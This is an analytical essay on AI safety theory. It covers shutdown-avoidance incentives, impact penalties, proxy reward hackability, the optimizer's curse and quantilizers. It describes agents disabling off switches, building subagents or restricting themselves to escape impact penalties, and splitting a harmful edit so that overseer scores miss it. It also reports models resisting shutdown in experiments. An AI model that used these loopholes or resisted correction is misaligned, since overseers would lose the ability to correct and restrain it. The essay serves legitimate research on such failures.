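Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, offer a partial reply. The rewards an agent received in training don't determine the rewards in situations that never came up there. If a trained agent faces shutdown in a new situation, we can swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for some state the agent can keep returning to, without changing any reward it received in training. If the agent cares enough about the future, the swap makes it avoid shutdown. Goals that lead an agent to resist shutdown can therefore fit the training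 data as well as goals that don't. This argument counts only goals compatible with training, but a forecast still requires an argument about which of those goals training tends to produce.

In May 2023, Turner added a disclaimer to the correction analysis, saying the analysis was technically correct but practically irrelevant to alignment. The analysis treats the reward function as the agent's goal and assumes that the agent's policy is optimal. In practice, reward is usually a signal for updating a neural network during training, and the trained network need not seek reward or be good at obtaining it.

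*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) partly answers Turner's objection to assuming optimal policies. It replaces optimality with retargetability, which roughly means that changing a decision procedure's parameters can redirect it from one outcome to others. The paper shows that retargetability is enough to produce power-seeking tendencies in a range of procedures, including some that learn from experience. But "tendencies" still refers to a count over parameter settings, so Thorstad's objection applies here too.

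In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are random. In a single decision with no later choices, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either of two acts with different expected consequences, which agrees with the top row of the table. Gallow also finds that random desires favour acts that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires, or give it more choices later. Disabling correction gives the agent more choices later, so these results support Turner's count in this environment. But they show no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources.

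Gallow also distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become one because it takes time and they might fail. Turner's agent can disable correction without losing any reward. Suppose instead that disabling it reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, and that the rewards for the endings are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The chance that allowing correction is best is then 35% with three uncorrected states, 19% with ten and 11% with a hundred. If disabling correction reduces the reward by 0.5, the chances are 73%, 59% and 51%. The chance can't fall below the size of the reduction, however many outcomes there are.

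In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the claim that agents seek power. An agent with random utilities is more likely than not to choose one position over another if the first offers everything the second does and more. But many positions can't be ranked this way. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out one of them and gets one of the other nine at random. In the other, it can raise the chance of one outcome to 25%, leaving each of the rest with a chance of 1/12.

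An agent that values nine outcomes at 1 and the tenth at 0 prefers to rule out the tenth, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 11/12, while an agent that values only one outcome prefers to raise that outcome's chance, which gives it 1/4 instead of 1/9. We therefore can't say which position a random agent would choose without knowing more about how its utilities arise. Tarsney expects power-seeking to be easier to predict in agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power. An agent that disables correction in Turner's model is in a similar situation, since it can reach any uncorrected state with certainty. Tarsney doesn't argue that real agents have random goals.

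Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If so, an agent could let people change its goals without being irrational, even though this would bring it less of its original reward.

Tarsney, Thorstad, Southan, Ward and Semler debate what the count could predict but don't measure how often trained systems accept correction. Schlatter's shutdown experiment gives some indirect evidence. An explicit instruction to comply almost eliminated resistance in two of the three models that had resisted most. The instruction didn't change what the models could do, so a count of outcomes would have predicted no difference. A more direct test would keep the instructions fixed and vary how many outcomes a model could reach by disabling correction.

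## Impact measures that compare acting with doing nothing

An agent with a badly specified goal will do less harm if it also has a reason to leave its surroundings alone. Designers can't list everything a household robot shouldn't break, so impact measures penalise large side effects in general. In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), Victoria Krakovna described this research as a minimal form of value alignment. Human values are hard to specify, but a general rule such as "have a low impact" might be enough to rule out catastrophes.

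### Reachable states and attainable goals

Krakovna and colleagues measure impact by which states the agent can still reach. They write *R*(*x*; *y*) for the reachability of state *y* from state *x*. In the simplest version this is 1 if the agent can get from *x* to *y* and 0 if it can't. The relative reachability penalty for being in state *s* when the baseline state is *s*′ is

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) × Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0),

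where the sum runs over every state *x* and |*S*| is the number of states. The penalty is therefore the average loss of reachability.

The worked example for relative reachability has two vases and so four states. An agent that has broken nothing can reach all four. After breaking one vase it can reach only two, for a penalty of 1/2, and after breaking both it can reach only one, for a penalty of 3/4. A cruder measure, which checks only whether the agent can get back to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the other. Relative reachability corrects this, but the added penalty halves with each vase broken, so the correction becomes weak when there are many vases. With a hundred vases, breaking the first adds 1/2 to the penalty, while breaking the tenth adds only 1/1,024.

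Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the list of states with a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each goal *i*, *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could expect on that goal after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. Under attainable utility preservation, the agent receives

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅).

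The numerator is the total change in what the agent could achieve. Dividing by the denominator expresses this as a share of what it could achieve after doing nothing, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Breaking factory equipment hinders many goals, so a random sample of goals will probably include some of those affected. In one gridworld, using five random goals was enough to prevent the side effect. Unlike relative reachability, this measure also penalises gains in ability.

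### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. To test it, Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld where a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal. The sushi is uneaten in the starting state, so agents with either penalty took it off the belt to keep the customer from eating it.

A second baseline is inaction from the start, meaning the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. But if the agent's task is to rescue a vase that would otherwise smash at the end of the belt, the agent incurs a penalty for as long as the vase stays intact. In the tests, agents with this baseline often rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt.

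The third baseline, stepwise inaction, compares each action with doing nothing for one step from the current state. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it intact, so the agent has no reason to undo the rescue. A one-step comparison can miss delayed effects, such as those of putting a vase on a belt. Both papers therefore use rollouts, which compare taking the action and then doing nothing for several steps with doing nothing throughout.

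Stepwise inaction also removes the agent's incentive to undo effects that it should undo. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, which could let in wind that knocks over a vase. With rollouts, the agent incurs the penalty for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce that penalty. A good baseline would encourage the agent to close the door but not to put the rescued vase back on the belt. The review describes this problem as unsolved. One proposal is to allow all such undoing but keep rewarding the agent while its task stays complete. However, this would give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown.

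### When doing nothing leads to shutdown

In the Correction gridworld of Turner and colleagues, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, but it shuts down before it gets there unless it disables its off switch within two steps. Suppose its only auxiliary goal is to stay on, worth 1 per step, with the paper's default discount factor of 0.996 and λ of 0.67. If the agent disables the switch, its expected auxiliary value is 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. If it does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch at the next, which has a value of 249 in the paper. The penalty for disabling the switch is then 0.67 × 1/249, or less than 0.003, so the agent disables it.

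With rollouts, doing nothing leads to shutdown and a value of 0. The difference is now 250, so the penalty is about 0.67. Reaching the goal ends the episode, which also leaves the agent unable to achieve anything more, so that step adds another penalty of about 0.67. The total penalty of about 1.34 is more than the reward of 1, so the agent lets the shutdown happen.

Turner and colleagues ran several variants, and only the full version avoided all three of these faults:

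| Penalty | Allows shutdown | Keeps the rescued vase safe | Doesn't block a passing pallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility, stepwise inaction with rollouts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same without rollouts | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same, penalising only decreases | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attainable utility, inaction from the start | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, starting state | No | Yes | No |
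| Relative reachability, inaction from the start | No | No | Yes |

A measure that penalises only decreases doesn't protect the switch, because an agent that avoids shutdown can do more than one that accepts it. Krakovna and colleagues found the same in their version of this gridworld, though agents with a starting-state baseline left the switch alone. The pattern didn't appear in another gridworld, where an interruption freezes the agent instead of ending the episode.

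The result also depends on the numbers. By the arithmetic above, the agent would disable its switch if the task were worth 2, or if λ were 0.4. More importantly, the result depends on the agent being shut down if it does nothing. Suppose instead that people press the button only when they see the agent misbehave. An idle agent would then stay on whether or not it had disabled the switch, so disabling it would change little compared with the baseline. The agent could disable the switch with almost no penalty and misbehave afterwards.

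### Splitting a large change into small ones

If an agent can only make a change of size 10 or do nothing, any penalty that grows with the size of the change will discourage it. Now add actions that make part of the change, and enough steps to use them:

| Rule | One change of 10 | Two changes of 5 | Ten changes of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 2 per step | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Sum of squared changes | 100 | 50 | 10 |
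| Sum of absolute changes, ignoring any below 1.5 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Sum of absolute changes | 10 | 10 | 10 |

One extra action can halve the squared penalty if the agent has a second step in which to repeat it. With only one step, the smaller action would only produce a smaller change. The agent can't reduce a plain sum of the changes this way, because the sizes of the steps along any route add up to at least the distance between its ends. Discounting weakens this limit a little, since later penalties count for less. With a discount factor of 0.996, the ten small changes have a total penalty of 9.8.

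Relative reachability simply adds up losses, so under stepwise inaction, breaking the two vases one at a time gives a penalty of 1/2 + 1/4, the same as breaking both at once. Attainable utility preservation also adds up absolute changes, but the 2019 formula divides each change by what the agent could achieve at that moment. This gives a smaller total penalty for gaining power gradually. If the agent doubles its abilities from 100 to 200 in one step, the penalty before multiplying by λ is 100/100 = 1. If it does so in ten steps of 10, the penalty is 10/100 + 10/110 + … + 10/190, or about 0.72. For a tenfold increase, the penalty is 9 in one step but only about 2.3 in very small steps. Gradual losses are penalized more than sudden ones, so halving its abilities gives a penalty of 0.5 in one step and 0.65 in five equal steps. A fixed divisor would remove the advantage of gaining power gradually,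 but the designer would then have to choose λ to suit the size of the auxiliary rewards.

With more actions, the measure is also more likely to miss a harmful one, just as an exception to Thornley's assumption became more likely with more ways of resisting shutdown. If the measure has an independent 5% chance of missing each of six routes to the same harmful effect, there is a 26% chance that it will fail to penalize at least one.

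### Building a helper

Stuart Armstrong's post *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes a loophole that doesn't depend on splitting or on errors. Attainable utility preservation measures what the agent itself could achieve, so the agent can build a subagent (a second robot) without changing its own measured abilities. In Armstrong's gridworld, the agent wants somebody to press a blue button, and its auxiliary goal is to press a red one. Its own route to the red button stays the same length while it assembles the subagent, so it incurs no penalty. It programs the subagent to wait two turns and then do whatever the agent wants. From then on the agent does nothing, which by definition incurs no penalty under stepwise inaction.

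A reader's comment on the post describes a more general way to avoid the penalty. If the agent could earn 10 on an auxiliary goal, it can build a robot that takes no orders and could earn 9 on the same goal. The agent could still earn at most 10, so its penalty is zero, even though two machines could now pursue the goal.

Rollouts in which the agent does nothing close part of this loophole, because they include what the subagent would do in the meantime. The agent then faces something closer to the inaction-from-the-start baseline. Under that baseline, Armstrong's agent can't take a short corridor past the red button, because being near the button would make it easier to press. A subagent can take the corridor, because the agent itself gets no closer to the button. But the subagent can't press the button, because the agent could then achieve its auxiliary goal just by waiting, so the measure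 now limits only pressing the button rather than the power to press it.

Armstrong judges that subagents mostly defeat attainable utility preservation, which is meant to limit power, but not relative reachability, which penalises only losses. Using many auxiliary goals would make a suitable subagent harder to design, but Armstrong points out that a capable agent in a realistic environment also has far more actions to design one with.

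The agent doesn't need a second robot. If it could stop itself from turning while it walks, it could take the corridor without being able to turn towards the red button. The penalty is calculated on the assumption that the agent could switch to the best policy for each auxiliary goal, so the agent can lower the penalty by restricting its own future actions. The agent's present penalty can also give it a reason to constrain what it will do later, a related fault that Armstrong, in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, traces to the same assumption.

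### Continuous spaces and systems in motion

Relative reachability depends on whether the agent can get to each exact state. In a continuous space, such as the possible positions of a robot arm, any noise in the agent's movements makes its chance of hitting a given state zero. Almost every state is then equally unreachable from the current state and from the baseline, so the penalty disappears. The cruder measure instead always gives the maximum penalty, because the agent can never get back to exactly the baseline.

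Krakovna and colleagues propose giving partial credit for reaching a similar state. If the agent can get no closer than a distance δ to a state, that state's reachability is e^(−δ). The designer must then decide how far a glued vase is from an unbroken one. If the distance is 0.1, breaking a vase that the agent can glue lowers the reachability of the unbroken state by only 0.10, but if the distance is 3, the reduction is 0.95. The original measure also compares every pair of states, which is infeasible for large environments. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a set of representative states instead, which the designer would also have to choose.

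Small actions can also have large effects. In a chaotic environment, an agent that moves around will eventually change the weather. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* argues that such an agent will do nothing if λ is large, while a λ small enough to let it move may be too small to prevent real damage. This problem gets worse as the agent gets better at predicting consequences. Describing the world in less detail helps only partly, since a change in the weather shows up in a coarse description too.

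It isn't clear what doing nothing means for a system already in motion, such as the car on a motorway. Krakovna and colleagues consider a car on a winding road, where releasing the controls at any point leads to a crash. If the agent spills coffee in the car, it gets no penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

Penalising absolute changes makes this worse. Suppose the car could achieve 100 on its auxiliary goals if it stays on the road and 10 after a crash. The measure penalises steering for this difference of 90 but doesn't penalise letting go of the wheel. The gridworld agent came to accept shutdown in the same way. The measure treats whatever follows from inaction as acceptable, whether people planned it or not. Penalising only decreases would let the car steer, but it would also let the agent disable its off switch.

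Nayebi defines inaction as leaving the state unchanged, so a moving car is compared with one frozen in place. Following the road would be a better baseline, but the designer would then have to specify safe behaviour for each task, which impact measures were supposed to avoid.

### SafeLife

The early gridworlds had dozens of states and one possible side effect each. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its eight neighbours are alive. The agent can move around and add or remove living cells next to it. It is rewarded for building patterns in blue areas or removing red cells, and for reaching the exit. Green patterns don't affect its reward, but they are easily destroyed. Wainwright and Eckersley score side effects by comparing where the green cells end up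 with and without the agent, averaging over 1,000 later states in each case. The benchmark has 100 fixed levels of each type.

In the first experiments, agents received a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. On static building levels, a penalty of 1 per cell reduced the side-effect score from 0.35 to 0.21 and task performance from 0.48 to 0.42. On removal levels with yellow patterns that grow at random, a penalty of 0.5 raised the disruption of those patterns from 0.09 to 0.91, because agents kept destroying new growth to restore the starting state, a larger-scale version of the sushi problem. On levels where the agent only had to find the exit, a penalty of 0.1 reduced the completion rate from 64% to 6.7% without making the agent any safer.

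Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tested attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks. They used a single auxiliary goal, the output of a network that had learned to compress what the agent saw into one number. They compared the result with the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

| Task | Reward compared with no penalty | Side effects compared with no penalty |
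|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns among random growth | 111% | 39% |

The measure was most useful in the last task, where the world changed by itself and agents with the starting-state penalty usually earned no reward. Agents with that simpler penalty caused fewer side effects in two of the static tasks but also earned less reward. Turner and colleagues evaluated agents on the same eight levels used for training. In a separate test, side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels. When the researchers raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving. They were surprised that using four or eight auxiliary goals instead of one gave worse results.

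SafeLife has billions of states, but the agent chooses from a short list of actions that includes doing nothing. The results are good evidence that attainable utility preservation can work in complicated environments, but the experiments didn't include a rich action space, an off switch or the option of building a subagent.

### Penalties for language-model agents

Nobody can compute exact attainable utilities for a language model that edits software. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces them with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller models or simple safety checks. At each step, the main agent has a finite list of candidate actions, including a cautious baseline such as deferring to someone else. The penalty for a candidate is the sum of the absolute differences between its scores and the baseline's. The system picks the action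 with the highest value to the agent after subtracting λ times this penalty.

The system also raises λ after each harmful outcome and lowers it slightly after each safe one. If the target is harm in at most 5% of steps, each rise is 19 times as large as each fall. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm stays at or below the target, even in adversarial situations, provided that a large enough λ eventually makes the agent safe. In tests on software tasks and text-based games, the rates of harm closely matched the targets. In the software tests, weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent that had been deliberately misaligned.

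This removes the need to choose λ in advance, but it loses some of the original measure's protection against splitting. Attainable utilities depend on the state an action leads to, so small changes add up, but an overseer's scores can be any numbers and need not add up. Suppose an overseer's score differs from the baseline by 10 for a single edit that opens a security hole, but by 0 for each of five edits that together open the same hole. Splitting the edit then reduces the penalty from 10 to 0, even though the formula is still a sum of absolute differences. Raising λ doesn't help, because the sum it multiplies is 0.

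If the harm shows up later, the system becomes more cautious about actions that the overseers can tell apart from the baseline. This caution can keep the rate of harm low when most harmful actions look unusual, but it can't undo the first breach, and a limit on the average rate still allows an occasional irreversible breach.

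## Proxy rewards with two, three and infinitely many choices

Impact measures limit the damage an agent does while pursuing a badly specified goal. A designer could instead look for a goal that is safe to pursue even though it isn't quite right, which Skalse and colleagues call an unhackable proxy. A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, and unhackable otherwise.

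Suppose the owner of a cleaning robot values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic alone raises the proxy reward from 0 to 1 and lowers the true reward from 2 to 1. A proxy can also be safe when it ignores how much each room matters. If the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, counting clean rooms is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, counting is hackable, because the attic and bedroom together are worth only 2.5 but count as two rooms, while the kitchen counts as one.

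But suppose the robot may also clean a room with some probability, and the proxy again rewards only the attic and the bedroom. Cleaning just the kitchen has a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. Cleaning just the attic half the time has a proxy reward and a true reward of 0.5. Adding this one policy makes the proxy hackable, because switching to it from cleaning the kitchen raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

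### One decision with two or three actions

The contrast between two actions and three is sharpest when the agent makes a single decision and its policy is a probability for each action. With two actions, the expected reward changes at a constant rate as the agent shifts probability from one to the other. A proxy that gives the actions different rewards therefore ranks all policies either correctly or exactly backwards. If the designer draws the two proxy rewards at random from the same continuous distribution, the proxy is safe half the time.

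Suppose a robot can leave the dishes, rinse them or wash them, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The proxy rewards are 0, 1.2 and 2, so the proxy ranks the three actions correctly. But if the robot washes the dishes 55% of the time and otherwise leaves them, its average true and proxy rewards are both 1.1. If it switches to always rinsing, the proxy reward rises to 1.2 and the true reward falls to 1.

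Rinsing is as good as washing half the time under the true reward, but as good as washing 60% of the time under the proxy. The two rewards therefore rank rinsing differently against any mixture that washes between 50% and 60% of the time. To avoid this, the proxy would have to put rinsing exactly halfway between the other two actions, which would make it the true reward in different units. The probability that a random proxy does this is zero.

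| Actions | Random proxies that are unhackable if the agent must pick one action | Random proxies that are unhackable if the agent can mix actions | Random proxies whose favourite action is truly the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/24 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 10 | about 1 in 3.6 million | 0 | 1/10 |

Two actions are a special case because their mixtures lie on a line, so the agent can move in only two directions. The mixtures of three actions fill a triangle, and each reward divides it into parallel lines of equal value. Unless the proxy's lines are parallel to the true reward's, the agent can move in a direction that raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

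### Large and finite sets of policies

This example illustrates a theorem that Skalse and colleagues prove for any Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. The theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means some policy together with every small enough change to its probabilities. If neither the proxy nor the true reward is constant across the policies in the set, the proxy is unhackable only if it ranks those policies exactly as the true reward does.

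The same problem can arise with only two actions if the agent faces more than one state. A policy for *S* states and *A* actions has *S* × (*A* − 1) probabilities that can vary independently. That makes two for one state with three actions, and also two for two states with two actions each. An agent that makes two separate yes-or-no decisions can therefore be as hard to give a safe proxy as one that chooses once from three actions.

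The theorem still applies if a designer considers only policies that a competent agent would use. The set of policies whose reward is within some fixed amount of the best contains an open set, however small that amount is. So does the set of policies that nearly always take the same action in each state.

For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy does exist. If we gradually turn the true reward into its opposite, two policies that were in the right order become tied before any swap places. The reward at that point ignores a distinction but doesn't reverse any, so it is unhackable. For the robot choosing how to deal with the dishes, rewards of 0, 0 and 1 would work.

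The argument also shows why the theorem needs the correction in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*. If the policies' visit counts all lie on one line, the first tie makes every policy tie. This always happens with two policies, and it happens with three if one is a mixture of the other two. A third policy can make a useful unhackable proxy possible when the visit counts don't all lie on one line.

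The theorem doesn't show that a designer's own proxy will be unhackable, and finding an unhackable proxy this way requires knowing the true reward. There may also be few such proxies to choose from. Skalse and colleagues analyze an environment with two states and two actions, which has four deterministic policies and so six pairs of policies. For any strict ranking of the policies that a reward can produce, only two of the six pairs can be tied without making all four policies equal.

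### Right reward, wrong predictions

An agent can also have the right reward but be wrong about what its actions do. For example, a robot might plan with a simulator in which carrying ten plates is as safe as carrying two. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a pair of world models, the true one and the agent's, as exploitable if one policy is better than another under the true model but worse under the agent's. If the set of policies contains an open set, the pair is exploitable unless the policies have the same ranking under both models or are all equally good under one of them.

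The proof for rewards doesn't carry over directly, because a policy's value is a linear function of the rewards but not of the transition probabilities. The new proof uses the change in value when the agent slightly adjusts its policy. If the direction of adjustment that raises value fastest differs between the two models, some small adjustment raises value under one and lowers it under the other. If the directions agree throughout an open set of policies, the two models must rank all policies alike. The same argument also proves the earlier theorem about rewards.

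The existence result for finite sets does not extend to world models. The paper's counterexample has three policies: one earns the full reward at every step, one earns nothing, and one falls in between. Every world model ranks them in the same order, so there is no safe pair of models that rank them differently. This disproves the general existence claim, but it doesn't show that finite sets are dangerous, because wrong predictions are harmless in this example.

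The paper then asks how far ahead an agent can safely plan if small disagreements are acceptable. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the agent's model misplaces for any action in any state. Two models are ε-exploitable if they disagree about a pair of policies and each prefers its own favourite by more than ε. This can't happen as long as 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks, is at most

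*H* = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

If ε is 1 (the most the agent can earn in one step), a model with an error of 1% is safe for 11 steps. Reducing the error to 0.01% extends this to 101 steps, so with a model a hundred times as accurate, the agent can safely plan only about nine times as far. The proof also implies that an agent planning within this horizon loses at most 2ε by using the wrong model.

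This guarantee holds for every set of policies, so adding actions doesn't weaken it if the agent predicts the new actions as accurately as the old ones. But δ depends on the worst-predicted action. If one unfamiliar action raises an agent's error from 0.01% to 1%, its safe horizon falls from 101 steps to 11.

### Small reversals and large losses

Skalse and colleagues say their definition of hackability is arguably too strict. The proxy for the dishes is hackable, but a robot that maximises it always washes the dishes, which is the best outcome. If the robot instead makes small random changes to its probabilities and keeps those that raise the proxy, only about 4% of the changes it keeps lower the true reward.

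The definition also counts policies that have a low proxy reward and a high true reward. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to come across a solution to climate change. They suggest ignoring reversals below a certain size, or weighting them by how likely the agent is to encounter them. Hackability alone doesn't measure how likely the agent is to do harm or how much harm it would do.

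*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small error in the proxy can lead to the worst possible outcome in a three-state environment. The agent starts in a common state worth 0, passes through a middle state worth −1, and reaches a goal with a large reward before returning to the start. If the goal is worth 20 and the agent spends 100 steps of each trip in the common state and one in each of the others, its true reward averages 19/102, or about 0.19 per step.

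Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the middle state +1, because that state leads to the goal. A full trip now averages a proxy reward of 21/102, or about 0.21, per step, but staying in the middle state gives 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible. It has only two actions, moving and staying, but the loss is large because it can't visit the goal often and can stay in the middle state forever. Marklund and colleagues also prove that a standard way of learning rewards from human choices can produce this kind of proxy, because people's choices partly reflect what they expect to happen next.

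### Choosing the highest of many noisy scores

The number of options affects the size of the error more directly when an agent picks the option with the highest estimated value. Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest is likely to be too high, an effect called the optimizer's curse. If three options are equally good and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the chosen option's estimate is on average 0.85 too high.

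The overestimate shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), it falls to 0.54 when the three true values are one unit apart and to 0.07 when they are three units apart. The original paper had understated these figures as 0.22 and 0.00.

With more options, the largest error grows. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the average overestimate for equally good options as the standard deviation of the error times the expected maximum of *n* standard normal variables. The last two columns below assume instead that the options' true values also vary, with a standard deviation of 1:

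| Number of options | Average largest error | Average proxy score of the chosen option | Average true value of the chosen option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

The proxy score is twice the true value throughout, so the disappointment grows with the number of options. But the true value grows too, so an agent with more options still makes better choices on average. Halving every score would remove the disappointment without changing what the agent picks.

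Additional options do more damage when one option is well understood and the others are not. Suppose a safe option is known to be worth 2, and every other option is worth 0, but the agent's score for it has an error with standard deviation 1. The agent wrongly prefers an alternative 2% of the time when there is one, 21% when there are ten, and 90% when there are a hundred. *Decision System Engineering* gives a similar result for ten bidders competing for an item worth the same to all of them. A bidder who knows the item's exact value wins only if the other nine all underestimate it, which happens about once in 500 auctions.

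An agent can reduce this problem by adjusting scores according to how reliable they are. *Regret Minimization with Noisy Observations* (2022) proves that always picking the highest score can be worse than the best method by an arbitrarily large factor, even if the errors average zero. It proposes adjusting each score by an amount that depends only on that option's error distribution. *Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that estimating how good the chosen option is and choosing the best option call for different corrections.

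These figures assume independent errors, but errors in a rich action space are often correlated. If the correlation between any two errors is 0.9, the average largest error among 1,000 options is about 1.0 instead of 3.24. Dividing a steering wheel's range into 1,000 positions therefore adds much less error than giving the car 1,000 unrelated actions.

### Why rare, very large errors are worse

With normal errors, an extremely high score still suggests that the option is good. Suppose instead that the agent scores 99% of options exactly right, but a fault adds between 100 and 10,000 points to each of the rest. The true values again have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If any available option has a faulty score, the agent picks the one with the largest fault, whatever its true value:

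| Number of options | Chance that at least one score is faulty | Average true value of the chosen option |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 0.55 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.39 |
| 23 | 21% | 1.53 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 0.00 |

The agent benefits from more options up to about 23, and then its choices get worse. With 1,000 options, it does no better than choosing at random. It would do worse than random if the faults tended to occur in harmful options.

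Heavy-tailed error distributions produce very large errors unusually often. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies them in language models trained on a learned reward. Developers commonly subtract from this reward a penalty for KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original model's. If the reward's errors are light-tailed, the best policy can reach arbitrarily high true utility as developers relax the penalty. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the original model.

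The penalty fails because it grows only with the logarithm of how rare an output was. Suppose the original model produces an output one time in a billion, and the trained model produces it one time in a thousand. The KL divergence is only about 0.013. If the output's error is 20, the average reward rises by 0.02. But if the chance of an error larger than *x* is 1/*x*², an output that rare has an error of around 32,000, and the average reward rises by 32. Rarer outputs have even larger errors and hardly increase the penalty. The model behaves as before 99.9% of the time, so its true usefulness barely changes.

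Kwa and colleagues measured the errors of existing reward models and found them consistent with light tails. They warn that future reward sources may have heavy-tailed errors, since heavy tails are common in other fields. An agent choosing among all possible texts has far more opportunity to find a one-in-a-billion error than an agent choosing between two actions.

### Experiments with finer and more numerous actions

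Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested the effect of action resolution in a traffic simulation where an agent controls the acceleration of self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. They rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step and kept the agent's neural network the same size. As they made the step smaller, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell.

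The result suggests that finer control gave the agent more ways to get the same proxy reward, and that the agent learned worse ones. If finer control had only made the task harder to learn, the proxy reward would probably have fallen too. But the result comes from one simulation with one network size, so it is limited evidence for a general rule.

Other results from Pan and colleagues show that an agent doesn't need many actions to exploit a proxy. They tested nine proxies in four environments and found that optimising five of them reduced the true reward. One of the five was in a pandemic simulation where the agent could only tighten, relax or maintain restrictions each day, but did so over nearly 200 days. The proxy ignored the political damage from restrictions, and larger networks imposed strict rules before people could see any sign of an outbreak.

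*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trained models to navigate screens over several turns, using actions such as "click" and "complete". The reward depended mostly on the final turn, and one model learned a shortcut involving "complete" instead of learning which sequences of clicks solved the task. Its outputs became much shorter while its reward rose quickly. Switching to a single type of action reduced the problem. The variety of actions was only part of the cause, because the model also received little feedback before the final turn.

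*HASARD* (2025) offers a counterexample. In this benchmark, based on the video game Doom, agents pursue a task while keeping safety violations within a budget. The simplified versions have 6 to 54 actions, and the full version has 864 plus two continuous controls. On the easiest level, a standard safe-learning algorithm called PPOLag stayed within its budget with the full set of actions but earned much less reward than with a simplified set. The environment measured violations directly, so the agent couldn't hide a violation by finding a new way to commit it. An imperfect measure of safety might have been less reliable.

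### Quantilizers

If the highest-scoring action is the most suspect, an agent could instead choose at random from a larger group of high-scoring actions. Jessica Taylor proposed such agents and called them quantilizers. *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates the problem they address with an agent whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

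*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a quantilizer, which starts with a base distribution, such as the actions people take when they demonstrate a task. It ranks these actions by proxy reward and samples from the top fraction *q*, so no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If the proxy never underestimates an action's value, and it overestimates actions from the base distribution by *k* on average, it overestimates the quantilizer's actions by at most *k*/*q* on average.

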